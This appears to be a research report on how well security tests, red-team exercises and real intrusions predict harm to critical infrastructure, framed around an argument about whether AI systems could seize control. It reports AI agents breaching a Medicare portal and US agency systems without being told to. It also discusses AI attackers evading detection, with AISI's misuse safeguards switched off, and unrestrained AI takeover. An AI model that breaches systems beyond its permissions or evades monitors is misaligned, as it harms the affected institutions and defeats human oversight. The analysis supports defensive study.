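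The NRC ran 33 exercises in 2025 at power plants and one fuel facility. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two (6 percent) ineffective. In the marginal exercise, the attackers destroyed some but not all of what they needed to. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of ineffective exercises ranged from zero to two a year.

This record is much better than that of the federal building guards, but the two tests measure different things. The nuclear exercises are announced, so they show whether guards who expect an attack can win a fight. They hardly test whether guards would recognize an intrusion they don't expect, which the guards at Y-12 failed to do. The mock attackers also stay within the design-basis threat, a defined set of attacker characteristics, equipment and tactics that a plant must be able to defeat. A plant could pass every exercise and still lose to a stronger force. Lyman (2026),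 in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, notes that the NRC has never required defenses against attacks by jets or drones.

The nuclear exercises have a large advantage over checkpoint tests because they follow the attacker to the goal. A GAO investigator who gets a baton into a Social Security office shows only that a breach is possible. When the defenders fail a nuclear exercise, the mock attackers have simulated enough damage to threaten a release of radiation, which would be a severe disruption. Neither test shows how a small group could hold a site once the police and the army arrived.

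### Do the tests lead to repairs?

All three kinds of site for which figures from different years exist seem to have improved.

| Sites | Earlier failures | Later failures | Why the comparison is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal buildings, FPS's own tests | 35 of 53 tests (reported in 2010) | About half of 488 tests (2020–2023) | The mix of items and scenarios may have changed |
| Airport checkpoints | 67 of 70 tests (2015) | About 80 percent (2017) | Both figures leaked, and the tests may have differed |
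| Nuclear power plants | 27 of 57 plants (by 1998) | 2 of 33 exercises (2025) | The rules changed, and the earlier figure counts plants |

Only the nuclear plants reached a low failure rate. The early figure comes from Lyman, who says plant owners had strengthened security before those tests and still failed nearly half of them. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, but agrees that plants have improved significantly and estimates that 5 to 10 percent now fail each year. The trade magazine POWER reported one failure in 23 exercises in 2014, so the rate was already low then.

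Nuclear plants had stronger reasons to improve. After 2001 the NRC raised its requirements, and in 2005 Congress made the mock attacks compulsory. A plant that failed had to record the problem in its corrective action program, and in serious cases the NRC can order a plant to shut down. These changes and heavy spending came at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the tests.

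Elsewhere, failed tests often led to little change. FPS gave "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80 percent of the records GAO reviewed, and managers can learn almost nothing from that label about what to fix. Some guards who missed a mock bomb got training in detecting explosives, while others got unrelated training. FPS began reviewing these remedies only in August 2023. According to Zenko, TSA headquarters neither required local directors to act on the lessons of its own covert tests nor tracked whether they did. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that TSA had improved its testing but still needed to fix the weaknesses the tests uncovered. GAO's *VA Medical Facility Security* (2026) reports that VA agreed with GAO's latest recommendations but had not fully carried out those from 2018.

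The results also depend on who runs the test. Zenko reports that screeners did worse when outside contractors took over covert testing at 40 airports from TSA's local staff, which suggests that the earlier pass rates had been too high. Small airports had struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognize. Defense Daily reports that in 2006 TSA officials warned field offices about an undercover test and passed on a description of a tester. The Energy Department's inspector general found a similar problem at Y-12, where two members of the guard force had seen simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 exercise.

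That history matters for the nuclear plants, because the NRC is about to give them more control over their own tests. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed letting plants write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and limiting how many difficult features a scenario can combine. King also proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", arguing that pauses and simulations distort the outcome and that the labels encourage a win-or-lose attitude. The commissioners accepted these ideas in April 2026 and went further, deciding that after the current three-year cycle the NRC should observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

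The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) argues that the wider changes to security inspections keep the same goals at about half the cost. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling. TSA's experience supports the critics, since people who test their own colleagues tend to get flattering results. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but a decline will be harder to detect without the yearly count of ineffective exercises.

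Guards and fences also cannot stop an intruder who breaks in through a computer network. NRC inspectors recorded 61 security findings at nuclear power plants in 2025, of which 41 concerned cybersecurity. Nearly all 61 were of very low significance.

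## Simulated attacks on computer networks

Tests of computer networks can track more of an intrusion than most tests of guards do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red teams that break into organizations the way a foreign intelligence service might. A few contacts inside the organization know about the exercise, but the staff who defend the network do not. The testers keep going after they get in, so the results also show how far an intruder can get and how long the defenders take to notice.

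### Five months inside a federal agency

In 2023, CISA tested a large US civilian agency's network without warning the agency. The testers got into one part of the network through a web server with a known flaw, which the agency had left unrepaired for three months. They got into the rest after an employee fell for a phishing email. There they found a file of passwords left behind by a former employee, including two, for powerful accounts, that nobody had changed in more than eight years. These passwords helped them take full control of the agency's Windows domain, the system that decides what each user and machine may do. The testers also used the network's trusted connections to other government bodies to reach a machine in one of them. According to CISA, audits rarely examine such paths, partly because the paths cross ownership and legal boundaries.

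After five months the testers revealed themselves. The agency's security center still did not appear to be investigating them.

The agency's security software detected several of the testers' tools, including the one in the deceptive email, but staff did not always check its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators noticed odd behavior and investigated it for weeks without the security center knowing, while the testers watched and avoided them. The security center could not quickly change its detection rules because several IT teams each controlled some of the security tools. Its staff also left one type of traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organization was monitoring it.

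This is unusually direct evidence for the first premise of the low-bar argument, because the agency's software caught some of the intruders' tools and its administrators suspected something was wrong, but nobody connected the two.

Some defenses worked, including the agency's identity management system, which blocked several common ways of misusing stolen credentials and slowed the testers down. Once the security staff knew about the intrusion and met the testers every week, they responded faster and found activity they had missed. The agency also deleted more than 30 percent of its service accounts, which programs rather than people use, and rebuilt whole groups of servers. An organization can therefore close part of the gap within months, at least with expert help.

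### Defenders who noticed

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month test of a critical infrastructure operator, done at the operator's request. The testers sent deceptive emails to 13 employees. One employee opened the harmful files, but a protection the testers had not known about stopped the attack. The testers then found a back door that was probably left over from an earlier, authorized security test. The operator's own security staff had already reported the flaw that exposed the back door, but its leaders had made the repair a low priority. About two weeks after getting in, the testers controlled the domain.

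CISA reported the flaw to the operator immediately, as it would for any critical weakness, which tipped off the defenders. They took a week to declare an incident. Over the next several weeks, they cut the testers back to four machines and kept them away from many sensitive systems for a time. They discovered one intrusion themselves when they noticed someone using a powerful digital key at unusual times. The testers and their contacts then agreed that the defenders should watch without blocking them, so that the exercise could continue. Nobody knows whether the defenders would have removed the testers completely.

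The breach was deep but stopped short of disruption. According to a CISA (2024) alert about the same test, the testers reached a dashboard for industrial equipment and could corrupt data coming from the equipment, which might have misled its operators. They never found a way into the network where the equipment ran.

Even an organization with good security can fail to notice an intruder. In a 2022 test described by CISA (2023), an operator with a mature security program never detected the testers, although two-factor authentication kept them out of one key system.

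In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reported that Pentagon testers had routinely found mission-critical flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. In another test, the intrusion alarm worked but went off so often that operators had stopped paying attention to it, much like the guards at Y-12. One program had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. These results are old and cover weapons then in development, so they are better evidence of how long the problem has existed than of how weak the systems are today.

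### One style of attack, two security teams

In a 2026 test, CISA's red teams attacked a government body and a water-sector organization at the same time with similar methods. According to *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026), three people at the water organization clicked on a malicious link, and its security staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The government body never responded effectively, which the testers knew because they were reading its security team's email.

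The government body had several security centers that could not see each other's information. Thousands of false alarms obscured the real ones, and analysts had little authority to act. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) adds that analysts dismissed one genuine alert as false after failing to identify the machine's owner.

At the water organization, CISA's contacts then gave the testers the access they would have had if nobody had caught them. The testers found many of the same technical weaknesses as at the government body and took over the domain too. When they reached a machine on the edge of the industrial network, the defenders noticed them again and isolated the machine, and the testers never entered the industrial systems.

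The two networks were therefore about equally easy to take over once an intruder had a foothold. They differed in whether somebody read the alerts and could act on them. An assessment that only listed technical flaws could have missed this difference.

These cases cannot give a failure rate for American institutions, because organizations volunteer for most of the tests and CISA publishes few of the results, perhaps choosing the most instructive. But drawing on its broader experience, CISA says in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* that its red teams commonly get into the system that controls a Windows domain, and that few defenders can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively.

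### A hardened network falls

All of these organizations had left something undone, such as replacing an old password or reading an alert. A test published in December 2026 makes it harder to argue that the remedy is to follow existing security advice, although that would be a reasonable conclusion from these cases alone.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the hacking skills of AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike many ranges, it has no deliberately planted route for attackers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network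 separates its corporate, management and research systems, protects its internal traffic, reserves a workstation for administrators and runs software to block malicious activity on its machines. Experts spent five months building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected it to hold "for a lot longer" than it did.

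AISI started each AI model without login details and told it only to take administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

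Eight months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a much easier AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system.

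| AISI range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
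| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The models come from two companies and did not all attack the same ranges, so the table does not show a single line of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra offer the clearest comparison, because both are OpenAI models that attacked Zero Energy.

The models' successful attacks resembled security research more than a search for obvious weaknesses. AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, says the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on any of its earlier ranges.

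Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. A larger uncertainty is that all 23 successful runs were against the same network. Those runs show that these models can reliably defeat this design, but not what share of hardened networks they could defeat.

### Easier and harder than a real network

Several conditions helped the models. For one, AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for cyberattacks. This matters a great deal to a company worried about ordinary criminals, but less to the low-bar argument, which concerns an AI system that its developers have failed to restrain.

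AISI had meant the models to take over some outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router let them reach protected internal services directly. The test is therefore better evidence about the inner defenses than the outer ones. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had no patches issued since September 2026. A network with that feature and the latest patches might have taken longer to break into.

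The router mistake is also a bad sign for defenders. Specialists spent five months on a small network whose whole purpose was to be hard to attack, and they still left an unintended opening. Companies with thousands of machines and a busy IT department presumably leave more.

In other ways, Zero Energy was harder to attack than most real networks. It had no employees to deceive and none of the clutter that builds up over the years. CISA's testers had relied on the employee who opened an email, the former employee's password file and the back door that nobody had removed. Martin reports that when AI models reached real organizations' systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, most of them also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most organizations now depend on, and this could have helped or hurt the models.

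Results from outside AISI are a reason for some caution. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the same model succeeded every time against Zero Energy, a network AISI also called hardened. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy lacked at least one strong protection and had nobody guarding it.

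The difference matters for how OpenAI classifies its models. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. Zero Energy fits the second criterion fairly closely, though its goal was narrow. It provides little evidence on the first, which requires success against "many" real systems.

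### The missing defenders

The largest gap in the test is that Zero Energy had no security staff. Its software could block some malicious activity automatically, but no person or AI system read the alerts, isolated machines or changed the defenses during an attack.

How much this matters depends on which real organization Zero Energy is meant to represent. At the federal agency, intruders went unchallenged for five months, so a model that needed 15 hours would have had plenty of time. The same is true of the government body in the 2026 test. The water organization's staff isolated infected computers within 20 minutes, so they might have stopped an attack like those on Zero Energy near its start if it had set off an alarm.

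An attacker's speed matters when defenders are watching. Suppose defenders have a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, then has an 11 percent chance of finishing first, while one that takes GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours has a 45 percent chance. If defenders instead have a 20 percent chance each hour, the faster attack succeeds only 3 percent of the time and the slower one almost never. Good monitoring can therefore defeat an attacker that is certain to win when nobody responds. These figures assume that both attackers are equally easy to detect. AISI's models had no human defenders to hide from, and an attacker trying to stay hidden might need longer.

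There is less evidence on whether AI models can evade detection than on whether they can break in. In Irregular's separate tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent success at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, it scored 52 percent, up from 51. The Zero Energy range measures exploitation but leaves out evasion, where the model barely improved. Irregular's skill tests did not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be better at evading detection.

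At least one company has put an AI defender into the simulation. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that when its automated defender closed connections and changed rules during an attack, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the set-up. This wide range suggests that the details of the network matter a great deal. The company is promoting its own approach to automated defense, so the result needs independent testing. Closing connections is a good defense only if the business can run without them, which is why Chismon wants a person to weigh such actions.

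Security companies' figures for attackers deserve similar caution. The defense contractor Booz Allen ranks AI models by how well they carry out cyber operations in a live test environment, and uses the results to argue that the United States must keep an advantage in defensive capability. A strength of the ranking is that it measures what the models do on the network rather than what they report having done. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how adding inexpensive software to a low-ranked model undermined the ranking. A model's score can depend heavily on the tools around it. This also applies to Zero Energy, where AISI noted that better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve on its results.

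A realistic test would need defenders who do not know when the attack is coming, face the usual high volume of false alarms, and must keep the company running. CISA's paired tests used human attackers against human defenders, while Zero Energy had an AI attacker but nobody to respond. Testing an AI attacker against human defenders would be expensive, but more useful than running another range exercise without defenders.

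### Is good practice still good enough?

In early November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the risk came about because longstanding weaknesses had been neglected, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Horne was probably right about most real networks, since attackers rarely need new methods against an organization that keeps eight-year-old passwords. But Zero Energy, which came four weeks later, had few long-neglected weaknesses to exploit, and the models devised new techniques. An organization that corrects its long-standing failings may find that the standard it was aiming for is now too low.

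This complicates the low-bar argument. If even a carefully built network falls, the attacker's ability explains more of the danger and incompetence explains less. That is worse for defenders, because following standard advice would not be enough to protect them.

However, Zero Energy was not optimally defended. Besides the missing staff, its owners had never used the same AI models to look for weaknesses before the attack. A company could run GPT-6.2 Astra against a copy of its own network for a few hundred dollars, repair what the model found and run it again. Nobody has yet reported how Zero Energy would fare after a few such rounds. If the models kept finding new routes at the same price, that would be much stronger evidence than the first result that attackers have the advantage.

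Attackers benefit from low prices too. At $168 each, attempts on 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million, which a government or large criminal group with an unrestricted model could easily afford. Even if every attempt succeeded, the attacker would have breached 10,000 networks but not necessarily disrupted them. Zero Energy ended when the model gained administrative control, so it did not test whether owners could recover by disconnecting machines, restoring backups or calling the police. The Cooling Tower result is closer to disruption because its target was industrial machinery, but it does not show how quickly engineers could switch to manual operation.

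The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results. Its post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), told organizations to reassess their risk. According to the summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Exposing fewer systems is easier because an organization can do it once, in advance. Patching within hours would be a drastic change for many institutions. The federal agency that CISA tested in 2023 took more than two weeks to install an existing patch, even after the testers had told their contacts there about the unpatched server.

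## Real intrusions into critical networks

Red teams stop once they have shown what they could do, whereas real intruders continue until they get what they want or someone removes them, and their victims suffer the damage. Real attacks are therefore the best evidence of how far a breach usually goes, although many of the attackers had their own reasons to go no further.

### Spies who stayed for years

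SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that thousands of organizations used to monitor their networks. GAO found in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) that Russian foreign intelligence officers were inside the company's network by September 2019. From March 2020 they hid a back door in Orion's official updates, which up to 18,000 customers received. They then chose the victims that interested them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those victims.

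The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the operation in December 2020 after asking an employee about a second phone registered to the employee's account. The employee knew nothing about it. The Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from its Orion server more than six months earlier, *Wired* reported in 2023. The department brought in outside experts and asked SolarWinds for help, but nobody worked out what was wrong.

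The spies read email and copied documents. As far as anyone knows, they shut nothing down, and the only interruption came when CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. The customers who received the back door had followed standard advice to install updates, so incompetence explains the case less well than it first seems to. SolarWinds narrowed the spies' initial point of entry to a few possibilities but did not settle on one.

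Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, worries American officials more because it seems to be preparing for attacks rather than stealing secrets. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group has been active since mid-2021 in Guam and on the US mainland, where its victims include water, energy, transport and communications organizations. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI concluded that it was positioning itself for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. The American Hospital Association republished their assessment as *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

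TechRadar's *Chinese Volt Typhoon hackers were able to infiltrate US critical infrastructure systems* reports that the agencies also found the group had kept footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years. Investigators often have to move back the start date of a hidden operation, and this finding puts the start of the campaign in early 2019 or before, about two years earlier than the date usually given.

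One of the few victims to speak publicly is the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. Volt Typhoon was in its network for more than 300 days in 2023, according to the industrial security company Dragos, and took information about how the utility ran its equipment. No customer lost power or water. The utility found out about the intrusion when the FBI called shortly before Thanksgiving. Its general manager said a contractor had failed to install an available firewall update.

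In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department broke up a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to disguise its traffic. The group came to rely more on a second system, which researchers at Lumen Technologies call Silent Train. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, describes it as a chain of hijacked devices that the group assembles for a session of about four hours and then takes apart. The group can build a new chain in less than two minutes, so authorities have no fixed network to take down.

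By October 2026, Lumen had notified hundreds of victims. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected. Some of the break-ins took skill. The researchers confirmed that the group had used flaws in four products that their makers did not know about, and it repeatedly targeted the central management tools that organizations use to control their other machines. An intruder who controls one of these tools may be able to do far more damage than the number of breached machines suggests.

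The other large Chinese campaign is more conventional spying. Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, from which China could learn whom American investigators were watching. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 victims in the United States and others in some 80 countries.

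Most of this was avoidable. A joint advisory by American and allied agencies that month traced the activity back to at least 2021 and reported no use of previously unknown flaws. One of its main recommendations, according to HSToday's *Joint Advisory Details Chinese State Sponsored Hacking of Critical Infrastructure*, was to patch flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting. A White House official said that a single administrator's account at one company gave access to more than 100,000 routers. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment, found that the group had stayed in one victim's network for over three years. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the agency had seen the same intruders in federal networks before anyone connected them with the telephone companies.

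In August 2025, CISA described the campaign as a deliberate and sustained effort to gain long-term access to critical networks around the world. Less is publicly known about Salt Typhoon's position since then than about Volt Typhoon's. In April 2026, CISA and agencies in several allied countries warned that Volt Typhoon and similar groups were still working through hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). That August, US authorities disrupted a similar years-long Chinese-backed operation that had targeted federal agencies and key industries, as Jones (2026) reports in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*.

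### Attackers who wanted to cause harm

Spies have good reasons not to disrupt the networks they break into, so the 2026 attacks on American water systems are a better guide to what happens when an intruder wants to cause damage.

An Iranian-affiliated group mainly targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. According to FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the group had been interfering with controllers in local government, water and energy since at least March. The agencies concluded that it was trying to cause disruption, probably in response to hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. It succeeded in a few cases, and the victims lost money. Some of its changes to the controllers disabled alarms and emergency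 shutdowns, so equipment could have become dangerous without its operators knowing.

The attacks grew in July. More than 30 community water systems in Minnesota came under coordinated attack, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, although investigators had not publicly blamed anyone at the time. CISA (2026) reported that intruders had locked operators out of their controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA later counted more than 100 exposed systems that attackers had targeted that month.

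The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Even if every one of CISA's cases involved a different utility, fewer than one in a thousand was targeted that month. Water pressure changed in some towns, but plant staff isolated the affected equipment in time to prevent major risks to public health, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Manual operation and each town having its own pumps explain the limited damage better than restraint does, since these attackers had no wish to stay hidden.

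Institutions performed worse than the damage alone suggests. A similar Iranian campaign that began in November 2023 had already compromised at least 75 controllers, so the water industry had more than two years' warning. Some utilities may not have known they were exposed, because contractors had installed cellular modems without documenting them. But the Environmental Protection Agency had also tried to require basic security measures, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). The Federal Communications Commission also reversed itself. In January 2025, after the first Salt Typhoon disclosures, it ruled that telephone carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks, and in November it reversed the ruling. These two reversals are stronger evidence for the low-bar argument's claim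 about slow institutions than any single break-in, because officials knew about the weakness and had already chosen a remedy.

*The Telegraph* reported that hackers backed by Iran broke into a British power plant around the time the American water attacks began, and that the plant shut down for four days. The attack reportedly had no effect on Britain's wider power supply. Sabin notes that the type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown. An industrial security specialist told her he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. If the report is right, the intruders stopped an important facility without the public noticing, because other plants made up the difference.

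### Attacks by AI agents

By August, hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device involved in the water attacks. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers needed to understand specialized equipment, but had not changed how they broke in. In Switzerland that autumn, AI agents did much more of the work.

On November 24, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks involving AI agents, which can search for weaknesses, choose tools, judge the results and plan the next step. Every attack the agency then knew of had succeeded, according to its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, gave a fuller count of five attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption,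 according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or the victims.

The Swiss agency said that such agents exploit default or easily guessed passwords and publicly known flaws, which they find in a fraction of the time a person would need. When a defense stops one method, they switch to another. Italy's national response team also observed AI agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which took internet services offline. Earlier that November, the NCSC had warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Switzerland confirmed such attacks within weeks, though they went no further than a breach.

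In *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026), Schütz points out that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. That is reassuring only if flaws are scarce, and Zero Energy showed that the newest models readily find them even in a carefully built network. Schütz's agency wants critical updates on internet-facing systems installed within 24 hours, whereas the Littleton utility's contractor had left its firewall unpatched for months.

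A person presumably chose the target in all these cases, but nobody did when AI models broke into real organizations' systems during security evaluations that summer. In June an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had also accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

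These incidents are small, but they bear directly on the third premise of the low-bar argument, that AI systems could make and carry out an adequate plan. They show that an AI system can breach a government's systems without being told to. The agents were not trying to disrupt anything or keep what they had, so the incidents are not evidence about the two higher levels of success.

### A pattern with two large exceptions

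| Case | Way in | Time before discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Tampered software update | About nine months after the first such update | Stolen email and documents |
| Volt Typhoon | Unpatched equipment, stolen accounts, some unknown flaws | More than 300 days at Littleton, at least five years elsewhere | Stolen information, no known disruption |
| Salt Typhoon | Known flaws in network equipment | Over three years in one case | Stolen call records and private communications |
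| US water systems, 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet | Probably short where operators were locked out | Boil-water notices, manual operation |
| Swiss attacks, 2026 | Not published for each case | Not published | Breached computers, no major disruption |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Not published | About three months before the government knew | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister |

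Intruders often get in through old, known weaknesses, though SolarWinds and some of Volt Typhoon's break-ins were exceptions. Victims tend to find out late, and often from somebody else. Physical harm, where there is any, is usually local and temporary. This is true of every case in the table, but not of two earlier attacks.

**NotPetya** was a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017. The attackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Ukrainian police said the small company behind it had ignored repeated warnings about its security. M.E.Doc's updates had contained the back door since April, but the destructive program was obvious at once because it made computers unusable. It spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. It also reused passwords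 it found on infected computers, so a single unpatched computer could endanger patched ones.

The program spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies and stopped work at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx. It even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk's chairman said the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days.

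Maersk was also lucky. It kept about 150 copies of the system that held its users' accounts and permissions, and each copy served as a backup for the others. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports that the program destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The backups gave almost no protection because they were connected to one another, but Maersk was able to rebuild from the one that survived.

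**Change Healthcare**, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that on February 12, 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. Company policy required it. The intruders copied data for nine days and then encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth cut Change off from the rest of its network to contain the attack and paid a ransom of $22 million.

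Pharmacies across the country could not process insurance claims, and hospitals went unpaid. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association, 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorizing treatment. UnitedHealth restored the most urgent services within weeks but did not fully restore its main claims service until November. The attackers also took the data of about 190 million people.

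In both attacks, the attackers got in by means as ordinary as any in the table, but more people and organizations depended on the first victim. Change Healthcare served much of a country's health system, and M.E.Doc gave the attackers a route into most companies that paid taxes in Ukraine, whereas a town's water pumps serve only that town. The size of the harm seems to depend less on how badly the victim was defended than on whether it was a shared point of failure, which a coordinated adversary would look for.

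Both attacks badly hurt many of the people they affected, but neither came close to giving the attackers lasting control, and no victims ended up taking orders from them. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was roughly a hundredth of one percent of the world's economic output that year, and the attackers could not steer the program after releasing it. UnitedHealth advanced about $9 billion to hospitals and doctors to keep them running.

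### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before being discovered. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the security company Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days for all the intrusions the company investigated in 2024, down from 416 in 2011. The espionage cases suggest much longer dwell times, usually months or years, but they are famous cases and may not be typical.

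The improvement is real, but part of it comes from a rise in extortion. Criminals who demand a ransom have to reveal themselves, which shortens dwell times without anyone becoming more watchful. Mandiant's median dwell time was 5 days when the attackers announced the intrusion, 10 days when the victim discovered it, and 26 days when another outsider reported it. In 57 percent of cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from someone outside the organization, a category that includes the attackers.

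Even the shorter detection times may be too long. The intruders at Change Healthcare needed nine days, so a defender who took the median 11 days to notice them would have been two days too late. AI agents that break into many systems within hours leave much less time. But finding a patient spy after a month instead of a year could prevent most of the loss.

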